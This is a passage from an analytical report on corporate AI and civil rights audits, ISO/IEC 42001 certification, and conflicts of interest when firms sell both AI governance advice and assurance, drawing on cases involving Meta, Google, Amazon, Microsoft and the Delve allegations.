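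Rashad Robinson, the president of the campaign group Color Of Change, said in Associated Press' *Facebook civil rights audit*, "What we get is recommendations that they end up not implementing." After 2020, the public had to rely on Meta's own updates. In *An Update on Meta's Civil Rights Progress* (2023), Roy Austin, the head of the new team, reported staff training, technology to distribute advertisements more equitably, and a public dataset for testing the fairness of AI models. He left in January 2025, on the day that Meta ended its diversity programmes. In a farewell post quoted in The Verge's *Meta's head of civil rights is leaving*, Austin said that members of the team would "continue their work" elsewhere in the company.

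### Myanmar, India, and Israel and Palestine

Meta paid assessors to study three conflicts and published critical findings about two of them. In November 2018, the company, then called Facebook, published BSR's report on Myanmar and accepted that it had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence. In September 2022, it published BSR's report on how it had moderated posts during the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. BSR found that Meta had removed too much content in Arabic and too little in Hebrew. It found no intentional bias but did find unintentional bias, which arose partly because Meta had an AI classifier to detect hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew.

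Foley Hoag began work on Meta's India human rights assessment in late 2019 and interviewed 40 academics, journalists and members of civil society groups. By January 2022, rights groups were complaining publicly about the delay. JURIST's *Civil society questions Facebook for delaying India human rights impact assessment report* (2022) cites a Wall Street Journal article reporting the groups' fear that the company was narrowing the report by raising technical objections and demanding more data.

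In July 2022, Meta released a four-page summary it had written itself. In it, Meta acknowledged risks such as hatred that incites violence, and mentioned that Foley Hoag had made recommendations. The summary did not include those recommendations, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, and Meta told Human Rights Watch (2022) that it had no plans to publish anything more.

The most serious allegation was that Facebook was lenient with hateful posts that favoured India's ruling party to protect its business there. According to Meta's summary, as quoted by Time, the assessors "did not assess or reach conclusions about whether such bias existed". The summary doesn't show whether Meta kept the question out of scope, or whether Foley Hoag lacked the evidence or decided against examining it.

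Meta told Time that it had to consider "legitimate security concerns" and that it did not agree with every finding. The security argument has some force, since even Access Now, a digital rights group that demanded the full report, accepted that such an assessment could expose Meta's staff to government retaliation. Access Now also objected that Meta was withholding the findings from the people who had given evidence. Article 19's *Meta* proposed redacting the dangerous passages instead, and suggested that Meta commission future reports in a form it could publish in full.

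Meta paid for all three assessments, so payment can't explain why it published two reports and withheld the third. The security risk may have been greater in India, or Foley Hoag's findings may have been more damaging, but outsiders would need the report to find out.

### Google and Amazon under shareholder pressure

By 2021, shareholders were regularly asking companies for racial equity audits. KPMG counted 19 such proposals in 2021 and more than twice as many in 2022 (cited in Fortune, 2023).

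Google's parent company, Alphabet, hired WilmerHale in September 2021 but did not announce an audit. In April 2022, it opposed a shareholder proposal for one and told shareholders that it had retained Debo Adegbile, a WilmerHale partner, "to inform our work and program development". It still did not reveal the review, according to The Washington Post's *Google Releases Civil Rights Review, Caving To Years Of Pressure* (2023). Google posted the report at the bottom of its human rights web page on 3 March 2023, hours after the Post revealed that the audit existed, according to AllSides' *Google releases civil rights review, caving to years of pressure* (2023).

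For 18 months, therefore, Google could have dropped the audit with little public embarrassment, though some outsiders knew about it because WilmerHale consulted more than a dozen civil rights organisations and other outside groups.

WilmerHale's review of Google was much wider in scope than Facebook's audit. The firm interviewed more than 200 employees and examined YouTube, Search, advertising, AI governance and the workplace. It criticized Google for sometimes translating its guidance on false election claims in advertisements directly from English, and recommended involving fluent speakers in writing it. The firm also criticized YouTube's rules for not explicitly banning deliberate misgendering.

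The published report's discussion of AI covers principles, training and lines of responsibility. It recommends a "mature, sustainable governance framework" for finding and fixing civil rights problems in AI products, but gives no test results for any of those products, so readers can't tell from it whether a Google model treated one group worse than another.

Entireweb, in what appears to be a copy of the Post's story, reports that WilmerHale had advised at least two technology companies on their sale to Google. This is weak evidence of a conflict of interest, because the firm was acting for the sellers. Google's parent paid the firm for the civil rights audit.

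Amazon's shareholders came close to forcing an audit in 2021, when 44% of them supported one, according to PRI's *Racial Equity Audit*. The company announced an audit the next year and chose the law firm Paul, Weiss to conduct it. Loretta Lynch, a former US attorney general, led the firm's team. The audit examined how Amazon's policies affected hourly workers, and Color Of Change (2022) criticised it for leaving out the company's products and its contracts with the police. The audit therefore did not address whether Amazon's AI products discriminate.

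Lawyers at Paul, Weiss held listening sessions across the country, surveyed thousands of workers and read hundreds of documents. Workers told them that promotion and discipline were unfair and that managers did not take complaints seriously. Rosenblatt reports in *Amazon’s audit found ‘perceptions’ of racial inequity in its warehouses* that the firm described these as "perceptions of inequity" and attributed them to an uneven understanding of Amazon's policies. But the firm also recommended that Amazon study the demographics of the workers it disciplined and dismissed, which could show whether the perceptions were accurate. The firm offered its explanation before Amazon had done that study.

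Amazon released the report on the Friday before a holiday weekend in 2024. The company stressed that the auditors had not suggested structural changes and described their recommendations as "ongoing iterative improvement".

### Microsoft's two reviews

In early 2025, press reports linked Microsoft's cloud and AI services to Israel's military campaign in Gaza. Microsoft (2025) reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm, which it did not name, to gather more facts. They interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. On 15 May, Microsoft announced that it had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms of service. It acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

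On 6 August, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft hired Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September, Smith told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the newspaper's account, including records of the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft shut off some of the ministry's subscriptions.

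Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, explained that Covington could not read the ministry's files because of the company's commitments to customer privacy, so the review used financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. But the investigators had a more precise allegation to check, and business records can show how much storage a customer rents and where, even if nobody reads the files. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access.

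The two reviews also differed in focus, since the first was mainly about physical harm and the second about mass surveillance. This only partly explains their different findings, because in May Microsoft had also cleared the ministry of breaching its terms of service, which prohibit mass surveillance.

Supporters of a shareholder proposal on Microsoft's human rights checks argue in *MICROSOFT HAS A DUE DILIGENCE PROBLEM* that the first review should have found the evidence the Guardian reported. Some of that evidence was inside the company, because the Guardian had relied partly on internal Microsoft documents. The supporters also complain that Microsoft never disclosed which staff the reviewers interviewed, what data they examined or how they defined harm. Without these details, readers can't tell whether the first reviewers overlooked the documents, had no access to them or never asked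 for them.

Microsoft paid for both reviews, so payment alone doesn't explain why they reached different conclusions. Payment may have affected how hard the first reviewers looked, but there is no direct evidence of this. According to the shareholders' briefing, Covington has worked for Microsoft for years and Smith is a former Covington partner. The firm still reported evidence that contradicted Microsoft's earlier statement.

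Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, from June 2026, says that Covington finished its work without changing its factual findings. The summary describes five areas of improvement, including stricter checks before Microsoft signs national security contracts and an anonymous channel for staff to raise concerns. These combine Covington's suggestions with Microsoft's own ideas. Microsoft did not release Covington's report, so readers can't check whether the company left out any of Covington's suggestions.

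Access Now asked whether and when Microsoft had learned that the unit was moving large amounts of sensitive data onto Azure, and that question remains open. It is also still unclear how Microsoft would stop the military from moving the work to its many other Azure subscriptions. The company would not explain this in September 2025, according to Associated Press' *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products*.

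### Access, follow-up and publicity

Assessors can reasonably reply that outsiders would have learned far less. No campaign group could have interviewed 200 Google employees or read Microsoft's invoices. An assessor hired by the company can also influence a product before its launch. BSR assessed Google's Celebrity Recognition tool, which identifies famous people in images, before Google announced it in 2019. Google's *Respecting rights* credits the assessment with helping the company build a product in a sensitive area. However, this account comes from Google, which published only a summary of BSR's work.

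Assessments of generative AI have been similarly hard to judge from outside. Microsoft reports that in its 2025 fiscal year it conducted a human rights impact assessment of how it develops and deploys generative AI. It says third-party experts typically carry out its formal assessments, but it released only an executive summary of this one.

Critics suspect that companies value these assessments mainly as a way to improve their own reputations. The Real Facebook Oversight Board, a pressure group, accused Meta of "whitewashing" in its summary of the India assessment. A company can gain credit by announcing an assessment and again by publishing a favourable summary, while the assessor's more awkward advice stays private. Facebook's audit doesn't fit this theory well, because it gave the company's opponents some of their best material.

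The complaint about follow-up is stronger. In *Meta Takes Steps on Civil Rights, More Work Is Needed* (2021), the Leadership Conference praised Meta for undergoing its audit but warned that "an audit alone does not fix problems". An assessor's contract usually ends with the report, and no regulator checks what the company does next.

Microsoft had earlier commissioned Foley Hoag, after another shareholder resolution, to assess its sales of cloud and AI services to American police and immigration agencies. In its 2023 report, which Microsoft hosts on its website, Foley Hoag called the company "a human rights leader among technology companies". It found no direct evidence that Microsoft's products had caused or contributed to harm, but it made 23 recommendations. It advised Microsoft to consider assessing its business with military agencies. According to the shareholders' briefing, Microsoft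 had not publicly confirmed that it had done so by the autumn of 2025, after The Guardian had reported on the Israeli military's use of Azure.

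## What does a paid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate prove?

Unlike the assessments that Meta, Google and Microsoft commissioned, certification under ISO/IEC 42001 must end in a pass or a fail. A company that passes gets a certificate it can show to customers. The certificate is evidence that an outside firm examined a sample of the company's procedures for managing AI and found that they met the standard, but not that any of the company's models is safe or accurate.

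### What the standard requires

ISO (2023), the International Organization for Standardization, published the standard together with its counterpart for electrical technology. It follows the same pattern as ISO's older standards for quality, the environment and information security, according to EVS, the Estonian standards body. A company has to:

- adopt an AI policy and assign responsibility for carrying it out
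- assess the risks of its AI systems and decide how to deal with them
- assess how those systems could affect individuals, groups and society
- put suitable controls in place and keep records of them
- monitor the results, audit itself, have managers review the system, and correct failures.

A company that sells software for summarising patients' medical records, for example, would have to consider what happens if a summary leaves out an allergy, put someone in charge of the problem, and test for it. *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Customer Guidance and Gap Analysis* (2025), which the British certifier ISOQAR wrote for its clients, says companies should compare impact assessment results with established thresholds and plan a remedy if the results miss them.

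The company sets those thresholds itself. If it decides that the software may miss one allergy in 200, an auditor can object that the company never studied the harm or that it ignored its own limit. But the standard sets no maximum error rate, so it doesn't rule out one in 200. Platforms have similar freedom under the Digital Services Act.

EY counts 38 controls in an annex to the standard. A company can leave some out if it gives reasons, and Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* tells customers that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls".

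### From choosing a certifier to renewal

The certifier DQS describes a two-stage audit followed by periodic surveillance. The Swiss certifier SQS states in *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* that certificates last three years, with a surveillance audit each year.

| Step | What happens | What the client decides |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a certifier | The client compares offers and signs a contract | Which firm to hire, and whether to insist on accreditation |
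| Scope | The client defines the activities and AI systems that its management system covers | What to include, subject to the certifier's review |
| Statement of applicability | The client lists the controls it uses and justifies leaving out any others | Which controls it needs |
| Stage 1 audit | The auditor reads the client's documents and judges whether it is ready | When to begin, and what to fix before stage 2 |
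| Stage 2 audit | The auditor interviews staff and samples records to see whether the client follows its own procedures | Very little formally, although it supplies the staff and records |
| Nonconformities | The auditor records each failure to meet the standard | How to correct the failure, or whether to dispute it |
| Certificate | Staff at the certifier who did not carry out the audit decide whether to issue it | How to advertise it, within the certifier's rules |
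| Surveillance audits | The auditor returns to check parts of the system | Whether to keep the certificate |
| Recertification | The auditor reviews the whole system before the certificate expires | Whether to renew, and with which certifier |

In stage 2, the auditor of the medical software might pick five recent releases and check whether the company tested each one as its procedures require. The auditor doesn't have to run the software.

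A nonconformity is major if it casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its purpose, and minor otherwise. Before issuing a certificate, the certifier must verify that the client has corrected any major nonconformity, but for a minor one it only has to accept the client's plan to correct it. A company can therefore receive a certificate while it still has known minor nonconformities. A major classification can delay the certificate, so the client has a reason to argue for "minor".

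The client's most important decision is usually the scope. Advisera's *ISO 42001 Requirements* says that the organisation itself must define and document which of its activities the system covers. ISOQAR advises clients to state their role (such as AI developer or user), the activities covered and their boundaries. One of its sample scopes covers a single hosted platform that sales and marketing managers use to check and report data.

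A certifier must check that the client's risk assessment covers everything within the scope, but this doesn't oblige the client to include its riskiest product in that scope. The medical software company could seek a certificate for only the chatbot that answers staff questions about holidays, and the certificate would be valid as long as its scope was clear. A customer who saw only the words "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" on the company's website would probably assume the certificate covered the medical software.

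Even when a certificate's scope is clear, readers may need the statement of applicability to find out which controls the client left out. In April 2026, the Austrian certifier CIS issued a certificate to the software companies Semantic Web Company and Ontotext (CIS, 2026). The certificate identifies their statement of applicability by a spreadsheet's file name, a version number and a date.

### Rules for certifiers

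ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, lists the client's fee as a potential threat to impartiality and requires certifiers to identify and manage such threats. A certifier may not sell consultancy on management systems or carry out internal audits for clients it certifies. Someone who has advised a client on its management system must wait two years before auditing that client.

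Advice can be hard to distinguish from auditing. BSI (2025), a large British certifier, sells a pre-certification assessment it calls "a voluntary and advisory step". Finding gaps before the formal audit is different from designing the client's system, but a client that pays for the assessment and then fails the audit may well complain. Clients can also get help elsewhere, sometimes from consultancies that also sell assurance.

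The standard does not limit how much a certifier can depend on a client's fees, or require clients to change certifiers after a set number of years. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to change auditors after ten years.

In July 2025, ISO (2025) added rules for AI in ISO/IEC 42006. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that the certification market was new and that certifiers' staff needed specific competence criteria. An auditor trained in information security may know how to check passwords and backups but not how to judge whether a company tested a model on the right patients.

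The final draft of the new standard (ISO, 2025) also includes a mandatory annex for calculating audit time, based partly on how many people work on the AI life cycle, from design to retirement. This should make it harder for a client to shop around for a certifier that will do a large audit in a day. However, a client that narrows its scope may also reduce the number of people counted, and the annex lets certifiers adjust the time.

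### What accreditation adds

An accreditation body checks a certifier's competence and impartiality, watches some of its audits, and can withdraw its accreditation. A certifier that is too lenient therefore risks losing accreditation, but the accreditation body doesn't repeat each client's audit, and the client still chooses and pays the certifier.

Certifiers also pay the bodies that accredit them, and in the United States they can choose between at least two. The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) accredits Schellman, which certified Anthropic, while the International Accreditation Service (IAS) accredits Mastermind, which certified Microsoft.

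A firm without accreditation can also issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. It may do careful work, but no accreditation body has checked its competence or impartiality, and customers who doubt a certificate can't complain to one. Accreditation for other standards doesn't cover ISO/IEC 42001. Amtivo, which certifies other management systems in Ireland, says in *ISO 42001* that it can't yet offer accredited certification for AI.

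Customers can check whether a certificate is genuine and still valid. They can search Schellman's *ISO Certificate Directory* by company or certificate number, and Google Cloud directs customers to IAF CertSearch, an international database.

### How AI developers advertised their certificates

Four large AI developers announced certificates between November 2024 and March 2025. ISO had not yet published ISO/IEC 42006, so the final version of the AI-specific rules did not apply to their first audits.

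| Company | Products covered, as the company describes them | Certifier | Accreditation body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Amazon Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe | Schellman | ANAB |
| Google | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app | Not named in the announcement | Not named in the announcement |
| Anthropic | Not stated in the announcement | Schellman | ANAB |
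| Microsoft | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat | Mastermind | IAS |

Google claimed the most for its certificate. Manfra (2024) wrote in *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified* that it gives customers further assurance that Google's AI services "meet the industry standards for quality, safety, and ethical considerations". A management system certificate can't establish this because it covers how Google manages its AI services, and the standard sets no level of quality or safety that the services must meet.

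Certifiers can be much more cautious. EY CertifyPoint certified Google Cloud's quality management system under a different standard, ISO 9001. It states on the certificate that the document is "not meant to express any form of assurance on the performance" of the organisation, because of the limits of checking only a sample.

Anthropic (2025) described its certificate as "independent validation" that it had implemented a comprehensive framework for managing risks. That description is closer to what the standard covers. Anthropic also listed "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" among the framework's key elements. A certifier can confirm that a company has a procedure for testing its models and follows it, but the standard doesn't define how rigorous the tests must be.

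Anthropic's announcement also doesn't name the products the certificate covers, and neither does Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), an entry in a public register. Anthropic says the certificate itself is available through its Trust Center. Anthropic lists the certificate on a help page about its business products and refers readers elsewhere for its consumer products. The certificate may therefore cover only the business products, but the help page doesn't establish this.

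Microsoft was clearer about scope. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* (Bell, 2025) names the two products covered, the certifier and the accreditation body, and says where customers can find the certificate and report. Microsoft has a separate certificate for Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot. Its *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* warns that customers who want their own certificate still need an assessor to examine how they use Copilot.

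A year later, however, Microsoft announced that Copilot had been "recertified", according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test*. Collab365's *Microsoft 365 Copilot passes another AI governance audit* identifies the March 2026 check as a surveillance audit. This fits the usual timetable, in which a certificate from March 2025 would not need renewal until 2028. A surveillance audit normally examines less than a recertification audit.

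By then, Copilot's default model had also changed to GPT-5, and customers could choose Anthropic's Claude models instead. Microsoft had added a third product, Copilot Studio, to the certified management system. The certificate could continue after the models changed because it covers Microsoft's process for reviewing new models and features rather than a particular model. For the same reason, a customer can't rely on it as evidence of how well GPT-5 performs in Copilot.

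### Clean audits, errors and alleged fraud

Microsoft's 2026 audit recorded no nonconformities or suggestions for improvement. AWS also reported no findings from its first surveillance audit, in November 2025. Thorough preparation or a lenient certifier could explain these results.

The announcements by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft don't include the length or cost of the audits, or what the auditors found before issuing the certificates. Companies that failed or gave up have no certificate to announce. The announcements therefore can't show how often certifiers refuse clients, or whether paying for the audit affected the outcome.

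Some certificates contain visible errors. In August 2026, LGAI Technological Center (2026), a Spanish certifier, certified the AI management system of Qualifyze, which provides audit management services. But the scope on the certificate describes an "Information Security Management System", the subject of a different standard, ISO/IEC 27001. Someone may have copied the text from another certificate, and the audit itself may have been sound. Even so, ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the scope on a certificate to be clear, and readers can't tell from this one which uses of AI the audit covered. Carelessness explains the error better than client payment does, since a confusing certificate is of little use to the client.

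A more serious case concerns security certificates. In March 2026, IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* reported an anonymous whistleblower's allegations that Delve, a start-up that sells software for obtaining compliance certificates, had fabricated evidence and sent customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks. In *Delve*, a writer using the pseudonym DeepDelver accused the company of drafting the auditors' assessments and tests in advance, and described how little work customers had to do to become "compliant".

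The accusations followed the leak of a spreadsheet linking to 575 confidential files, according to Sulat's *The $300 million compliance factory that certified nothing*. The files were 494 SOC 2 reports, which are American reports on a company's security controls, and 81 ISO/IEC 27001 certificates. None was described as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

If the accusations are true, clients paying their auditors was only part of the problem. Delve also prepared the evidence and supplied the auditors with customers, so an auditor who rejected Delve's work would have risked losing many clients at once. Companies could use similar software to prepare for AI certification, since the two ISO standards have much the same structure. What the case shows about accreditation depends on whether the firms that issued the 81 certificates were accredited. IANS warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates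 may bear the legal consequences themselves.

Certifiers could make ISO/IEC 42001 certificates easier to judge by publishing how many applicants they refused, how many certificates they withdrew, and how many days they spent on each audit relative to the number of people it covered.

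## Can a firm sell both AI governance advice and AI assurance?

A firm can legally sell both, sometimes to the same client. A certifier may not design a company's management system and then certify it under ISO/IEC 42001, but voluntary AI assurance often has no such rule.

### What the firms sell

The "Big Four" accounting firms are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. *Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI products* (Kissin, 2025) reported that Deloitte, EY and PwC were preparing to sell assurance on AI systems such as those in self-driving cars. The firms hoped to repeat the profits they had made from checking companies' environmental and social reports.

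These firms also give advice, such as helping clients write AI policies and design controls. A readiness review falls between advice and assurance, with the firm telling the client what a formal examination would probably find. PwC's *Building trust in your AI systems* advertises support "from initial assessment of readiness through formal independent assurance". PwC UK (2025) describes its assurance as distinct from its advice on AI risks, controls and governance. PwC Canada (2025) offers its "AI Trust" services to both advisory and audit clients. Consulting.ca's *PwC Canada launches new AI governance certification solution* (2026) reports that the firm has sold ISO/IEC 42001 certification since February 2026.

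KPMG added AI assurance to a wider set of AI services in September 2025 (Bramwell, 2025, *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings*). KPMG's second study of platform audits lists staff from its technology assurance and technology law teams together as its experts on complying with the Digital Services Act. EY's *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026) advises company directors on voluntary safety commitments that six AI companies made in September 2026. One of its authors is a partner in EY's risk consulting business.

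These pages show that the same firms sell advice and assurance, but not that any firm has designed a client's controls and then vouched for them.

Kissin found that some "assurance" was light-touch advice or a check against a single law. EY's UK technology risk leader, Pragasen Morgan, told Kissin that none of the Big Four was ready to give complete assurance on an AI model, because models change and may react differently to the same situation. PwC UK instead offers formal assurance over "relevant AI controls", meaning the client's procedures for managing its AI. Consultants design such controls too, so a firm's advice and assurance businesses can easily end up working on the same controls.

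### How a firm ends up checking its own work

Suppose a bank uses an AI model to decide on loan applications. It pays an accounting firm €400,000 to design a framework for managing the model's risks. The firm recommends that the bank compare approval rates for men and women every quarter and investigate any gap above five percentage points. A year later, the bank wants to show business partners that the framework works, so it asks the same firm for an assurance report saying so.

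The firm's assurance team finds that the bank carried out all four quarterly checks and that the gap never exceeded five points. But the model has been rejecting an unusually high share of older applicants, and the framework did not require the bank to compare age groups.

Another auditor could report this as a flaw in the design. To report the same flaw, the firm that designed the framework would have to tell the bank that the €400,000 design was defective, and the bank might ask for a refund. The firm could avoid this by reporting only on whether the bank had followed the framework. Readers of that report would not learn about the older applicants, even if every sentence in it were true.

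The firm may also miss the problem by accident. Consultants who did not think of age when they designed the framework may not think of it when they test it either. Using a different team for the assurance work makes this mistake less likely, but the firm still has a financial reason not to criticise its own design.

A readiness review is less risky if the firm only points out what is missing, such as a comparison of age groups. If the firm also writes the new procedure, it will be checking its own work when it later gives assurance.

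### Which rules would stop it

The answer depends on what kind of report the client wants and who writes it.

| Type of report | Could a firm report on controls it designed? |
|---|---|
| Voluntary assurance by an accounting firm | Sometimes, if the client made the decisions and the firm can reduce the self-review threat to an acceptable level |
| Voluntary assurance by a firm outside the accounting profession | Usually, unless its contract or a standard it has adopted forbids this |
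| Platform audit under the Digital Services Act | Not if it sold the related work in the 12 months before the audit |
| Accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certification | No, if the controls belong to the management system it is certifying |
| Bias audit under New York City's Local Law 144 | Not if it helped develop the hiring tool; the rule doesn't clearly cover advice on the controls around the tool |

The accounting profession's ethics codes do not ban selling both outright, but they forbid a firm to make management decisions about the matter on which it gives assurance. The consultants may therefore recommend the five-point limit as long as the bank decides whether to adopt it. The firm must then judge whether the remaining self-review threat is acceptable, and may use a separate team to reduce it. But a bank with no AI specialists may approve whatever the consultants recommend, which formally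 satisfies the rule but leaves the firm checking its own advice.

The White House commitments do not settle whether a firm can sell both AI governance advice and AI assurance. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes them as a self-regulatory framework. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that they call for independent assessments without defining independence or explaining how to handle conflicts of interest, such as when an evaluator helped design the controls under review.

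Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from rules that kept out less qualified competitors. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary from the audit firm A-LIGN, openly acknowledges the same interest, arguing that a credible market would protect the public and stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. The gap both firms describe is real, although both have services to sell.

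The timing makes self-review more likely. The six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and set dates in January for standards on their internal controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). A company that has just hired an auditor may be tempted to ask it to help design the controls.

### Auditing a platform and its owner's accounts

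Many of the accounting firms that did the first platform audits under the Digital Services Act already had relationships with the platforms (Scott, 2024, *5 Things to Know about the Digital Services Act’s First Risk Assessments*).

Some of them also audit the accounts of the company that owns the platform. EY audits five Google services under the Act and is also the financial auditor of Google's parent, Alphabet (2026). In the first round, EY audited Facebook, Instagram and Apple's App Store while also auditing the accounts of Meta and Apple. Deloitte audited Bing and LinkedIn while auditing the accounts of their owner, Microsoft. Amazon, by contrast, used EY for its accounts and KPMG for the Amazon Store.

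The European rules allow a company's financial auditor to audit its platform too. The financial audit checks the company's accounts and the platform audit checks how it treats its users, so the firm isn't normally reviewing its own work. The firm also already knows the company's systems. Using the same firm may even reduce the risk of self-review, because American rules restrict the consulting that a financial auditor can sell to its client. EY audits Alphabet's accounts, so it has less freedom to advise Alphabet than a firm that doesn't.

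Outsiders can't easily check whether a platform's auditor also sells it consulting. Google (2025) published EY's second report on the Google Play app store with the contract attached. EY's appendix on independence says the contract "notes our compliance" with the ban on related services. The contract states that EY "has assessed and concluded" that it meets the conditions. Neither passage lists EY's other work for Google or explains why it was unrelated to the audit.

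Another clause requires Google to look for business relationships with EY, except those in which EY provides professional services. That search would therefore not cover consulting work, although Google had to check separately that EY met the Act's conditions.

The contract also creates a smaller self-review risk. Google, like Meta, has to define unclear legal terms itself, but the contract allows EY to help word the definitions that appear in its report. If EY had suggested a definition of "without undue delay", it might hesitate to call that definition too loose. The contract doesn't show whether EY gave such help.

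EY also got the audit committee's agreement to the work in advance. Alphabet's *Audit Committee Charter* makes this committee of directors responsible for appointing the company's financial auditors and ensuring their independence. Involving the committee takes some power away from the managers whose work EY examines, but the client still makes the decision.

### Several fees from one client

Google blacked out the platform audit fee in the published contract. Under the visible terms, EY charges by the hour at agreed rates, up to a limit that the two sides can discuss. This gives EY less reason to cut its work short than a fixed fee would, at least until its charges reach the limit.

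American companies listed on a stock exchange must disclose what they pay their financial auditor each year, divided into audit, audit-related, tax and all other fees. Alphabet's shareholders can see what EY earns from the company in total, but these categories need not show the price of the platform audit. Amazon's disclosure covers EY, its financial auditor, but not KPMG, so it doesn't show what KPMG earns from Amazon.

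Suppose a firm earns €20 million a year from a company's financial audit and €2 million from its platform audit. A harsh platform report could cost the firm €2 million a year if the company replaced it only as platform auditor, or €22 million if the company replaced it in both roles. The larger loss is less likely, because a listed American company has to announce a change of financial auditor and investors may ask why.

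The effect on the firm's judgement also depends on who makes the decision. A firm with €40 billion in annual revenue hardly depends on a client that pays it €22 million, which is less than 0.1% of that revenue. But the partner in charge may work for that client most of the year, and losing the client could damage their career.

EY gave Google Play a negative opinion in 2025 even though it also audited Alphabet's accounts. It had given Google's services negative opinions in the first round too, and Google then appointed it again. Auditing the accounts therefore did not stop EY from reporting breaches, but nobody can tell whether EY would have reported more without that work.

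### Specialist firms that sell software or advice

Smaller firms combine services too. Among the auditors of New York's hiring tools, Holistic AI also sells software for managing AI risks, and DCI Consulting advises employers on how to hire without breaking discrimination law.

A software subscription can matter more to a small firm than an audit. Suppose a firm with €1 million in yearly revenue sells one client an audit for €15,000 and governance software for €100,000 a year. That client supplies 11.5% of the firm's revenue, and most of that depends on the client staying happy with the software. If the software also calculates the fairness figures that the auditor relies on, the firm has to check its own product.

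The Digital Services Act would prevent much of this, because the European Commission gives software maintenance as an example of a related service. New York's rule is weaker, because software that monitors a hiring tool is a separate product from the tool.

### The case for combining them

People who have built AI controls know where those controls tend to fail, and a firm that only audits may struggle to attract them. Desai argues that good assurance needs both technical evaluators and professionals who know how to examine controls and evidence.

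But a firm can get technical skills without advising the clients it audits. It can use its consultants' knowledge to audit clients it doesn't advise, or work with a partner. Desai cites a joint service from the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, and AIUC, which runs a certification scheme for AI agents. The service combines a standard examination of a company's security controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

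Large firms can also separate their advisers from their auditors, with different staff and managers. This helps most with flaws that people honestly overlook in their own work, and less with the financial conflict if both teams' profits go to the same partners.

Finally, a firm that approves bad controls risks its reputation and may have to pay damages. Morgan's caution suggests that these risks have some effect, since Kissin reports that potential liability was one reason EY expected AI assurance to take time. However, EY's contract with Google generally limits damages to the fees Google paid in the previous 12 months for the services that caused the loss. The limit does not apply to fraud or wilful misconduct. Google also has to cover certain claims that others bring against EY after seeing its reports. A firm's reputation suffers only if people find out about its mistakes, which is less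 likely when the client shows the report to just a few business partners.

### What evidence there is

No firm appears to have faced a public enforcement case in 2025 or 2026 for giving assurance on AI controls it had designed, and no survey appears to measure how often firms do this. The lack of cases is only weak evidence that the practice is rare, because clients seldom publish assurance reports and voluntary assurance has few rules to enforce.

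In Britain, companies assessing their own products may be the more common problem. Kissin cites government research showing that hundreds of firms supply some form of AI assurance, and reports that AI developers provide most of it.

The closest case is Delve, a start-up accused of fabricating evidence for security certificates. Separate audit firms signed the reports, but they depended on Delve for customers. If the accusations are true, splitting advice and assurance between two companies did not protect anyone who relied on those reports.

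## What do AI auditors say about pressure from clients?

Much of the evidence about pressure on auditors comes from the auditors themselves, because clients seldom publish assurance reports. Researchers questioned auditors from several industries for *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022), *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez, 2024) and *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024). Auditors described clients who kept reports private, held back data and ignored advice. They said much less about whether this had changed their conclusions.

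| Study | When | Who took part | How researchers found them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costanza-Chock and colleagues | September–October 2021 | 152 survey respondents, of whom 56 had worked on an audit; ten separate interviews | 57 replies from a list of 438 people in the field, and 95 through social media and a newsletter |
| Schiff and colleagues | April–August 2022 | 34 people at 23 organisations in seven countries | 100 invitations, using LinkedIn, company websites and personal contacts |
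| Ojewale and colleagues | Before February 2024 | 35 people in 27 interviews | Professional contacts and referrals |

Many of these people were not client-paid auditors. Only 16 respondents to the 2021 survey said they had audited under contract. Five of the 23 organisations in Schiff and colleagues' study audited themselves rather than other companies. Ojewale and colleagues also interviewed journalists and government staff. The first two studies were done before New York began enforcing its hiring law, and all three before the first platform audits appeared, so they mostly describe audits that no law required.

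### Why clients buy audits or refuse them

In 2021, auditors ranked cost and the difficulty of getting companies to agree to an audit as their two biggest barriers. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran the auditing firm Parity, told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that many legal teams thought a company was safer not knowing how much its models discriminated. An audit lead inside a social media company had heard a similar argument, that if companies looked, they would find a problem and have to fix it. O'Neil's account of losing work because lawyers were nervous was therefore not unusual.

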